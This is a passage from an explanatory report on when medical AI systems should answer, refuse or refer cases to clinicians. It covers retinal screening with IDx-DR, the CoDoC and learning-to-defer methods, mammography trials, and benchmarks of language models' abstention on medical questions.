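Patients whom the program has refused once are harder to diagnose than average, so a threshold that works for patients as a whole may be too low for them. Suppose a clinic photographs the eyes of 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have a cataract, a clouding of the lens. At this threshold, the program answers 90% of patients with clear lenses and gets 2% of those answers wrong. It answers 40% of patients with cataracts and gets 25% of those answers wrong. The clinic retakes the photograph of every refused patient, and these percentages stay the same for each new round of photographs.

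| Photograph | Patients | Share with cataracts | Answered | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 10% | 8,500 | 262 | 3% |
| Second | 1,500 | 40% | 1,050 | 76 | 7% |
| Third | 450 | 80% | 225 | 38 | 17% |

The program and threshold stay the same, but the error rate more than doubles with each retake because a larger share of the remaining patients have cataracts. The error rate over all three rounds is still under 4%, so a clinic with a 5% target could easily overlook the increase.

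The direct remedy is to set a second threshold using labelled patients whom the system refused and the clinic then photographed again. If the system refuses 15% of patients, the clinic would need about 6,700 patients to collect 1,000 for this second calibration set. If the clinic uses a different test the second time, it also needs labelled results from that test.

A simpler option is to calibrate the whole procedure at once. The clinic runs every calibration patient through the first photograph and any retakes, then counts the errors in the final answers. The guarantee covers the error rate across all answered patients, so the rate among those who needed a retake may still exceed the limit. A separate copy of SafePredict for retaken photographs could detect their higher error rate over time, provided the clinic finds out the correct diagnoses.

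The problem would not arise if the program could calculate the true probability of each diagnosis given both photographs, because that probability would already reflect everything the earlier refusal revealed about the patient. A reading with a 97% chance of being right would have that chance whether or not the system had refused the patient before, so the clinic could use one cut-off for everyone.

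The probability has to take both photographs into account. A probability based only on the second could be accurate for the average patient but too optimistic for someone whose first photograph was unreadable. Wald's test meets this requirement because its ratio includes every earlier result. Retaking photographs until one happens to pass the threshold violates it if the earlier ones are discarded.

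### Unreadable photographs in eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. Treatment works best if doctors find it early, so screening programs look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. It is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of such systems. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, cites the manufacturer's figure that more than 1,000 clinics use it.

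IDx-DR takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks their focus, colour balance, exposure and view of the retina, and a second makes the diagnosis only if they pass. If they fail, the operator learns whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality and can retake them. Unlike a confidence threshold, this check depends on the photographs rather than the program's confidence in its diagnosis, so a sharp photograph of a borderline case would pass.

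*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led to the authorization of IDx-DR. The trial took place at ten US primary care sites and was funded by IDx, the company that made the system. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. They could make three attempts with each patient. If all three failed, they gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and made up to three more. Of the 852 participants with a completed expert grading, 819 got a result from IDx-DR.

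| Attempt | Eye drops | Share of the 819 results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 64.7% |
| 2 | No | 8.5% |
| 3 | No | 3.2% |
| 4 | Yes | 19.7% |
| 5 | Yes | 3.4% |
| 6 | Yes | 0.5% |

Retaking the photographs under the same conditions didn't help much. The second attempt worked for about 22% of the participants who needed it and the third for about 10%, but the fourth, with eye drops, worked for about 71%. Narrow pupils stay narrow between attempts, so the operators had to widen them with the drops to get better photographs.

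The accuracy figures combine participants who got a result on the first attempt with those who needed several, so they can't show whether later readings were less reliable, as in the cataract example. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of clouded lenses on sensitivity, which is mildly reassuring.

### Counting the patients who got no result

The other 33 participants got no result after the whole procedure. Experts found that 10 of them had more than mild retinopathy, the level at which IDx-DR should refer a patient. Abràmoff and colleagues left all 33 out of their main accuracy figures, which were a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% after statistical adjustment. The table uses the unadjusted counts to show how much leaving them out affects the accuracy figures.

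| How the 33 participants count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| As wrong results | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| As referrals to an eye specialist | 88.0% | 86.3% |

Counting the refusals as wrong results would have put the unadjusted sensitivity below the trial's 85% target. Counting them as referrals is more realistic if the patients see a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues also give a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, but that calculation concerns 40 other participants, who had no completed expert grading.

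Leaving out 4% of participants made only a small difference, but the share left out can be much larger outside a trial. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, studied 1,716 patients at a German diabetes hospital, where staff took the photographs without eye drops. IDx-DR refused 438 patients because of image quality, and another 133 lacked the required photographs, so only two thirds got a result. Its sensitivity was 90.2% among patients with a result, but fell to 52.7% when Poschkamp and colleagues counted everyone with retinopathy who got no result as missed.

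Neither figure describes a screening programme that refers everyone without a result. Of the 313 patients with more than mild retinopathy, IDx-DR detected 165, wrongly cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. If all 130 saw a specialist, the programme would miss only the 18 and its sensitivity would be 94.2%. If none of them did, it would miss 148.

The high sensitivity comes with many extra referrals. The programme would send 900 of the 1,716 patients to a specialist, 571 of them only because they had no result. Those 571 were more likely to have more than mild retinopathy than the patients who got a result (about 23% compared with 16%), but most of them still did not need a referral.

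### What a refusal costs the patient

The calculation above assumes that referred patients go to their appointments, which can be difficult. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google screening program. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. The program could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

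*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in *MIT Technology Review* about this study, reports that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed no disease and resented sending patients on unnecessary trips. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing images.

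In Pauker and Kassirer's terms, a referral in these clinics had a large R. Better lighting or another photograph during the same visit would burden the patient much less than a trip to another clinic. Google's researchers began working with local staff on changes, such as training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases.

A later study from Thailand's national programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The programme referred 31.5% of them, but this figure combines patients with signs of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight, so we can't tell from it how many had to travel because of a refusal.

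### Results from 2025 and 2026

Unreadable photographs are still a problem, mostly in older patients. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 875 patients at the same German hospital in 2020 and 2021. Many of them are probably also in Poschkamp and colleagues' study, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence. Staff used no eye drops and couldn't retake photographs once IDx-DR had rejected them. The program gave a result for 63.4% of patients.

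| | Result | Photographs rejected | No full set of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 63.4% | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| Average age | 46 | 61 | 64 |
| Average pupil width | 4.3 mm | 3.5 mm | 2.7 mm |

Pupil widths come from the 141 patients who had them measured. The overall result is very close to that of the first attempt in the 2018 trial, which succeeded for about 62% of participants with an expert grading. Retakes and eye drops raised the trial's success rate to 96%. The comparison is rough because the patients were different, but it suggests that the follow-up procedure matters at least as much as the software.

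Hunfeld and colleagues avoided eye drops because they can trigger acute glaucoma, a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure, and screening has to work without an eye specialist present. But they cite a Rotterdam study in which this happened to only 2 of 6,760 people. With a risk that low, eye drops look well worth offering to patients whose first photographs fail, if the clinic can deal with the rare emergency. Practice also helps. One medical student's share of unreadable photographs fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

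The refusals at this hospital don't seem to be due to an overly strict quality check. In Poschkamp and colleagues' study, an ophthalmologist could read the photographs of only 71% of patients, slightly more than IDx-DR's 67%, so a less strict check would have added few reliable readings.

Another program, RetCAD, gives a severity score from 0 to 5 to every patient with a photograph, even a poor one. It also scores the photograph's quality and recommends a referral if the quality is too low. It flagged 7% of the patients at the German hospital for low quality. With the manufacturer's referral threshold, RetCAD's sensitivity was only 70.4% among patients with photographs. Poschkamp and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1, which raised sensitivity to 93.6% but cut specificity from 93.9% to 69.1%.

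With the lower threshold, a screening programme would refer 766 patients using RetCAD, compared with 900 using IDx-DR. Either system would miss 2 patients with severe retinopathy. But Poschkamp and colleagues chose the threshold on the same patients they used to test it, so RetCAD would probably do somewhat worse on new patients. RetCAD's developer also supplied the analyses for free.

Refusal rates are hard to compare. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an overview for eye specialists, warns that differences in patients, photography and reference standards make comparisons between studies unreliable. The definition of an unreadable photograph also varies. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a 2026 study, an image counts as unreadable if the two people checking it disagree. *Real-world validation of an AI-based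 non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study from Liberia, evaluates accuracy only among patients with readable images, which leaves out the people a clinic has to call back.

A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a good sign. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study from India, tested a program that graded 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 of the 686 unreadable, including 21 with cataracts, but the program rejected only 4 of those 50. It graded the other 46, and the study had no human diagnosis to check those grades against.

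## Refusal as referral to a clinician

Retaking the photograph won't help if the image was clear and the program still couldn't reach a diagnosis. The clinic can instead refer the patient to a clinician. The clinician's mistakes also affect patients, but they don't count towards the target error rate.

### The error rate of the whole service

In the example of 1,000 scans, the program answers 800 and gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 3.75%. Clinicians read the other 200. These scans are harder than average, so suppose the clinicians get 15% of them wrong, which adds 30 errors. The whole service then makes 60 errors in 1,000, or 6%, even though the program is within its 5% target. To keep the rate for all patients at 5%, the clinicians could make at most 20 errors on their 200 scans.

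In general,

overall error rate = coverage × program's error rate on answered cases + (1 − coverage) × clinicians' error rate on referred cases.

Whether 60 errors is a good result depends on how many the clinicians would make reading all 1,000 scans themselves. The table gives the total errors for several clinician error rates.

| Clinicians' error rate on the 200 hard scans | With referral | Clinicians read everything, 2% wrong on the other 800 | 5% wrong on the other 800 | 8% wrong on the other 800 |
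|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 26 | 50 | 74 |
| 15% | 60 | 46 | 70 | 94 |
| 35% | 100 | 86 | 110 | 134 |

In every row, referral leads to 14 more errors than having clinicians read every scan if they get 2% of the easier scans wrong, and 10 fewer if they get 5% wrong. These differences don't vary between rows because clinicians read the 200 hard scans under both arrangements, so their errors on those scans cancel out. Referral reduces errors only if clinicians would get more than 3.75% of the other 800 wrong. A hospital deciding whether to install such a system therefore needs to know how often its clinicians misread easy scans.

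A stricter target can make the service worse. Suppose the hospital lowers its target to 2%, and the program now answers 600 patients and gets 12 wrong. It refuses 200 more patients than before, and it would have misread 18 of their scans. If clinicians misread 24 of those 200 scans, total errors rise from 60 to 66. Clinicians also have twice as many scans to read.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold refers patients when the program is unsure, whether or not the clinician would do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, in which the program also learns how accurate the human is on different kinds of case. The paper gives the example of melanoma without pigment, which might be hard for a program to recognise. If it is even harder for doctors, it may be better to release the program's doubtful prediction than to refer the patient.

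*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the rule that minimizes total errors. The rule refers a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the program. The table applies this rule and a 90% confidence threshold to two imaginary patients.

| | Program's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Confidence threshold | Learning to defer |
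|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma without pigment | 70% | 60% | Refer | Answer |
| Condition the doctor knows well | 92% | 99% | Answer | Refer |

Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty κ, whereas learning to defer uses the expert's chance of error on the case at hand. Chow's rule is therefore the special case in which the expert is equally accurate on every case. Mozannar and Sontag also allow an extra penalty for the expert's time, so that a busy clinic can leave a case to the model unless the doctor is more accurate by some margin.

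Learning to defer can conflict with a target error rate. Suppose that among 40 of the 200 referred patients, the program would misdiagnose 16 moles and the clinicians 20. Releasing the program's predictions for these 40 patients would cut total errors from 60 to 56. But the program would then make 46 errors in 840 answers, a rate of 5.5%, which is above the 5% target. The hospital has to choose between meeting the program's target and having fewer errors overall.

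Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on public data about defendants' reoffending and patients' health. A second program, given some extra information, stood in for the human. In one test, they flipped 30% of the stand-in's predictions for younger defendants, or for men in the health data, which left it less accurate overall than the first program. Learning to defer sent the stand-in fewer cases from the group it handled badly and more from the other group. The best combinations of the two programs were more accurate than either alone, and at every referral rate they were more accurate than a method that ignored the stand-in's weaknesses.

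Madras and colleagues tested their method on simulated decision-makers because real decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate. A program that makes predictable errors on one group is much easier to learn about than a department of radiologists. The tests show that the method can exploit a difference in accuracy, but they don't measure how large or stable such differences are among clinicians.

### Training the program around the expert

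Mozannar and Sontag show that a hospital can waste its program's capacity if it trains the program as usual, estimates separately how often its doctors are right, and compares the two to decide which patients to refer. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups of patients perfectly, but the program can only separate diagnoses with a straight line. A program trained on everyone does badly on both groups, because no single line works for both. It would be better to train it only on the smaller group and refer everyone else.

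Their method therefore learns the diagnoses and the referral rule together. It needs past cases with the correct diagnosis and the expert's own diagnosis for each. The network has one output for each possible diagnosis and an extra one for "defer", and all the outputs add up to 1. Training minimizes, over all past cases,

−log(output for the correct diagnosis) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(output for "defer").

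Each training case raises the output for its correct diagnosis, and also the output for "defer" if the expert got the case right. For a yes-or-no question where the more likely answer has a probability of 70% and the expert is right 60% of the time, the ideal outputs are 44% for that answer, 19% for the other and 38% for "defer". The program gives the more likely answer because its output is the highest. If the expert were right 80% of the time, "defer" would have the highest output, at 44%, and the program would refer the case.

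The drawback is that the hospital must be able to retrain the program, but regulators often authorize a medical program in a fixed form, and its manufacturer may not share how it works internally.

### How CoDoC decides

CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, works with a program that the hospital can't change. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, developed it at Google and DeepMind, and published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It is a meta-algorithm that uses only the program's score, from 0 for certainly healthy to 1 for certainly diseased. A hospital would set it up as follows:

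1. Collect past patients with three items for each: the program's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC doesn't need the images.
2. Choose the score above which the program's answer counts as "diseased".
3. Estimate how common each score is for each of the four combinations of clinician's opinion and true diagnosis. Smooth these estimates so that a few unusual patients don't distort them.
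4. Choose how much weight to give to sensitivity and how much to specificity.
5. At each score, calculate whether the program or the clinicians do better under that weighting. This difference is the *advantage function*.
6. For a new patient, release the program's answer if the program has the advantage at that score, and otherwise refer the patient.

Suppose every error counts the same. Among 1,000 past patients with scores near 0.05, the program misdiagnosed 3 and the clinicians misdiagnosed 20. Among 100 patients with scores near 0.4, the program misdiagnosed 15 and the clinicians misdiagnosed 8. CoDoC would therefore accept the program's answer near 0.05 and defer to a clinician near 0.4. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) includes a graph of this typical pattern, in which the program handles very low and very high scores and clinicians handle those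 in the middle.

CoDoC sets the limits by comparing the program with clinicians, which distinguishes it from an ordinary confidence threshold. The smoothing also matters when there are few past patients, because many pairs of limits then fit the data equally well, and some of them will do badly on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC did better than a plain search for limits when it had fewer than 1,000 past cases. With large datasets, the two gave nearly identical results.

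### Testing CoDoC on past mammograms

The largest test used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women in the UK. Doctors found cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. British screening uses double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The table shows results for CoDoC at two settings, with the referred women's mammograms sent to double reading.

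| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Compared with double reading, the setting that favours sensitivity would find about 14 more of the 414 cancers and cause about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its specificity as "non-inferior", but they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points. Double reading gave false alarms to 3.9% of healthy women, so that rate could more than double and still count as non-inferior.

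The setting for specificity is more convincing because it improves both figures. It would avoid about 200 false alarms and reduce the average number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. According to the abstract, CoDoC cut false alarms by 25%, but the specificities in the table imply a cut of about 21%.

CoDoC also did well on mammograms from a US hospital with a different program. Its specificity was 90.9%, compared with 84.5% for radiologists, at the same sensitivity. However, the US test set had only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity could easily be quite different in another sample.

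All these tests used historical records. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical" and say none of it took place in clinics. A hospital using CoDoC chooses a balance between sensitivity and specificity, and the error rate among answered cases follows from that choice rather than being held at a chosen figure.

### When clinicians have no advantage

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Five commercial programs and a group of radiologists had read the films of 23,954 people to decide who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC improved the specificity of three programs by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points while referring roughly one film in three or four to a radiologist. It didn't improve on the two strongest programs.

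To test whether a better referral rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and learn from the test patients themselves. This should make any method look better than it is, but CoDoC still produced almost no improvement for the two strongest programs. Their scores contained almost no information about which films the radiologists would read better.

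The radiologists may still have been better on some films, and a rule that used the film as well as the score, as learning to defer can, might have identified those films. But a hospital that used either program with a confidence threshold would have paid radiologists to read difficult films without improving accuracy. The hospital could find this out before installing the program by running the same check on its own records.

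Results are better when the model and the radiologist are good at different things. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for staging liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. With the two combined, radiologists had to make 74% to 92% fewer assessments.

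### Decision referral in German breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a simpler rule with two thresholds. The program clears a mammogram as normal if its score is below the lower threshold and marks it as suspicious if the score is above the upper one. A radiologist reads everything in between. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the program, funded the study.

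The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal mammograms from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. Leibig and colleagues simulated referral by combining the program's confident decisions with radiologists' original decisions on the rest.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of mammograms correctly cleared by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
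| Program alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, set to clear more | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The program was worse than a radiologist when it had to read every mammogram, but letting it refer some of them to a radiologist gave better results on both measures than a radiologist alone. As in the example of 1,000 scans, the gain comes from the cases the program answers. A hospital that rejected the program because of its overall accuracy would have missed this gain.

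The comparison is with a single radiologist, although German screening uses two. Leibig and colleagues left out cancers that screening had missed, so at least one of the two radiologists had detected each cancer in the dataset. The sensitivities therefore measure what share of these cancers each arrangement would find, but not how many cancers everyone would miss.

### Sorting mammograms is not referral

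Vara's program later went into routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. In this study, called PRAIM, radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use a viewer that showed the program's results. The program tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. If the program rated a mammogram highly suspicious but the radiologist called it normal, the viewer displayed a warning called the "safety net".

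After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two radiologists used the viewer, compared with 5.7 when neither did, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Doctors called back 37.4 women per 1,000 for further examination when the viewer was used and 38.3 when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance.

These are the strongest results from practice in this field, but they come from sorting cases for human readers rather than from referral. Radiologists still read every mammogram, and the tags let them read those tagged normal in a batch. Similarly, software that moves urgent scans to the top of a list may help patients get treatment sooner, but it doesn't issue any diagnoses. A referral system replaces the human reading for the cases it answers, so nobody checks those answers for errors.

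Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the program, and doctors would have called back 15% fewer women. Among women whose radiologists used the viewer, doctors called back 1,905 with a normal tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving their mammograms unread would have spared 1,885 women an unnecessary examination and missed 20 cancers. The detection rate would have stayed high because the safety net led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers in the same group.

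The number of missed cancers could be higher than these figures suggest. Some women with a normal tag may have had cancers that both radiologists also missed, and Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to find them. The two groups of women in the main comparison also differed, because some radiologists read the mammograms tagged as normal in the new viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with weights, and several checks gave similar results, but random assignment would have been more reliable.

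A target error rate of 5% would be useless in mammogram screening. Across the study, doctors found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms tagged as normal, an error rate of about 0.02%. But so few women have cancer that a program clearing every woman would have an error rate of only 0.6%. Screening studies therefore report sensitivity and specificity instead.

Two other trials that Eisemann and colleagues discuss fall between sorting and referral. In MASAI, a randomized trial, the program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and detection rose by 20%. In ScreenTrustCAD, the program replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection rose by 4%. A radiologist still read every mammogram in both, so neither trial measured how patients fare when the program alone clears them.

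### Patients who stay in ordinary screening

A refusal can also return patients to the ordinary procedure instead of sending them to a specialist. Hitzl, Lenzhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Two Machine Learning Models to Economize Glaucoma Screening Programs*, developed software for an Austrian screening programme. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and can cause blindness, usually without symptoms until it is advanced. The software predicts whether an eye will go ten years without developing open-angle glaucoma, the most common form in Europe, or needing treatment to lower its pressure. People with a confident prediction could skip screening for ten years, and everyone else would be screened as before.

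Hitzl and colleagues studied one eye from each of 585 people with complete records. Within ten years, 41 of the eyes developed glaucoma or needed treatment. The program refused to make a prediction for 332 eyes (57%), including all 41 of these, and its predictions for the other 253 were all correct. A refusal does very little harm here, because these people continue with the screening they would have had anyway.

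The perfect score includes the 468 eyes that Hitzl and colleagues used for training, so only the other 117 eyes tested the program on new cases. If it answered 43% of those as well, it made about 50 predictions on new eyes. Even with no errors in 50 predictions, its true error rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Fifty eyes picked at random would have included three or four that developed glaucoma or needed treatment, so the program probably does better than chance. But the result is weak support for the claim that 43% of eyes can "safely be excluded" from screening for a decade.

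The 585 people with complete records ten years later are also a small part of the 6,889 who entered the screening study, and they may differ from the rest. A wrong prediction would do serious harm, because someone who feels well and has permission to skip screening has no reason to see an eye doctor. Hitzl and colleagues plan to test the program at other university eye clinics.

### How referral could change the clinician's work

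The simulations of CoDoC and decision referral reuse diagnoses that radiologists made while reading every case. They assume that the same radiologists would make the same diagnoses if they saw only the referred cases. If clinicians in the example of 1,000 scans get 5% of the easier scans wrong, referral reduces the number of errors from 70 to 60. But if reading only hard scans raised their error rate on those scans from 15% to 20%, referral would no longer reduce errors.

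Referral could considerably change the mix of cases radiologists see. In PRAIM, about one mammogram in 160 showed a cancer that doctors later confirmed. Without the mammograms tagged as normal, the rate would have been about one in 70. Radiologists might stay more alert if they found cancer more often, or they might start to see it where there is none. They would also lose routine practice in reading normal images, which could matter most for trainees. Decision referral changes the mix less if the program also handles the most suspicious mammograms. Leibig and colleagues describe the share of cancers among referred mammograms as similar to that in the whole population.

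Referral also saves less time than the number of cases suggests, because the referred cases take longer to read. Radiologists who used the viewer in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. About 59% of their mammograms were tagged as normal, so leaving these unread would have saved about 46% of their reading time. A hospital that cut its staff by 59% would leave the remaining radiologists with too little time for the hardest mammograms.

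### What to tell the clinician about a refusal

A clinician who knows that the program refused a case might look more carefully, but might also overestimate the chance of disease, since a refusal means only that the program's confidence was low. In Leibig and colleagues' design, the radiologist doesn't see how the program classified a referred mammogram. The radiologist can still work out that the program didn't clear it, because a cleared mammogram comes with a normal report already filled in. Neither their simulation nor PRAIM measured whether this knowledge affects accuracy.

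Showing the clinician the prediction that the program withheld is riskier because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. In the example, the program would have misread 70 of the 200 referred scans, and the clinicians misread 30. If clinicians adopted the program's prediction for a randomly chosen quarter of these scans, their errors would rise from 30 to 40 on average. A clinician who has learned to trust the program's released answers would be especially likely to trust the withheld ones too much, because they are its worst.

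Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini point out in *Calibrating Reliance* that clinicians often misjudge how much to rely on a program's second opinion. Some follow it too readily, and others ignore it when it is right. PRAIM's safety net is meant to limit overreliance by showing its warning only after the radiologist has called the mammogram normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, so they didn't follow the program automatically. The follow-up results needed to tell whether they rejected the right warnings are not yet available.

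Any change in clinicians' behaviour also affects how well the referral rule works. CoDoC and learning to defer compare the program with clinicians as they performed when the hospital collected its data. Once the system is running, clinicians no longer read the cases the program answers, so the hospital can't tell whether the comparison still holds. Random audits would keep the comparison up to date if the hospital mixed the audited cases with the referred ones without telling clinicians which are which. This would also give clinicians some ordinary cases to read.

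## Language models that must answer, ask or refer

Most diagnostic programs score each label on a short list and choose one. Alshamlan's brain-tumour classifier only picked one of four labels, even though it used a model that can write. A language model can also reply in its own words. It can choose to ask for a missing fact or recommend that a doctor take over, which a clinic normally has to arrange outside the software.

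### Measuring confidence in a written answer

To apply a confidence threshold to a language model, the clinic needs a score for each answer. It can use the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) compared such scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if the scores were random.

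| Score | Correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's words | 40.0% |
| Stated confidence | 58.5% |
| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 60.2% |
| Agreement among eight answers | 67.7% |

Word probabilities did worse than chance. They measure how predictable the wording is, and a fluent explanation of the wrong diagnosis can be very predictable. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can use the probability of the option letter instead, if the developer releases it. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's o4 out of part of their study, *Knowing When to Abstain*, because OpenAI doesn't release these probabilities for its reasoning models.

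A language model's probabilities can also fail to reflect new information. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B asked questions to identify one of 20 animals. The uncertainty calculated from its probabilities stayed roughly level as it received answers, while the average size of its conformal prediction sets fell, as a measure of uncertainty should. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of uncertainty scores also varies with clinical specialty and question type, so a threshold that works for cardiology may not work for dermatology.

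### Refusing when the prompt allows it

The simplest way to make a language model refuse cases is to tell it that it may abstain. Unlike a calibrated threshold, this does not let a hospital set an error rate. The share of wrong answers depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, and with prompting alone, a hospital that wants fewer errors can only reword the prompt and try again. A hospital can combine the two methods by counting the model's abstentions as refusals and applying a calibrated threshold to the remaining answers.

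On ordinary medical exam questions, the best models could answer everything and still meet a 5% error target. OpenAI's o1 ranked first on Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) in April 2026, with 96.52% accuracy, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on these questions because scores have levelled off. But exam questions include the facts needed to answer them and list the right answer among the options, while patients often leave out something important. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) write in *When Confidence Fails* that the reliability of language models under uncertainty is still poorly understood.

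*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQAbstain, a benchmark that deletes the correct option from medical exam questions and adds the option "I abstain". Abstaining is then the only acceptable choice, and the prompt describes it as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. State-of-the-art models still rarely abstained, even when the prompt left out the question and gave only the options. A model that answers without the question is probably picking an option by default, so the fact that it answers other questions is weak evidence of high confidence in the diagnosis.

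Machcha and colleagues' benchmark, MedAbstain, separates the effect of missing information from the effect of being allowed to abstain. It uses questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions, in four versions:

| | No option to abstain | Option to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete question | Original | Tests whether the option alone changes the answers |
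| Key details removed by GPT-4.1-mini | Tests whether missing facts raise uncertainty | Tests whether the model abstains when it should |

The study measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets that contain the correct answer 90% of the time, using 30% of the questions for calibration. Removing key details from the questions barely changed most models' uncertainty. Adding an option to abstain raised it much more, although GPT-4.1 did not always follow this pattern. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

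Machcha and colleagues conclude that an explicit option to abstain makes abstention safer. Some of the increase in set size could be mechanical, however, because the option adds one more answer that a set can include. The small effect of missing details is more worrying, because a confidence threshold cannot reliably flag cases that lack key facts if the model is almost as sure without those facts as with them.

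*MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a test by the developer Cortico Health, provides the closest evidence for newer models. It scores 20 models on 900 cases and compares them with a system that escalates every patient. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 73.5, but its lead over the next four (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, worse than escalating everyone. In a first round of checks, the scoring rules failed three of Cortico Health's own criteria, mostly on one group of cases, which Cortico Health then set aside. The scores also combine different kinds of mistake, so a hospital can't convert them into an error rate.

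### Asking the patient for more facts

MediQ, a benchmark by Li and colleagues (2024), turns MedQA questions into conversations. One model plays the doctor and starts with only part of the patient's description. It can question a second model, which plays the patient and has the remaining facts. Models made worse diagnoses when Li and colleagues simply prompted them to ask follow-up questions, as Yang and Wu (2026) note in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*.

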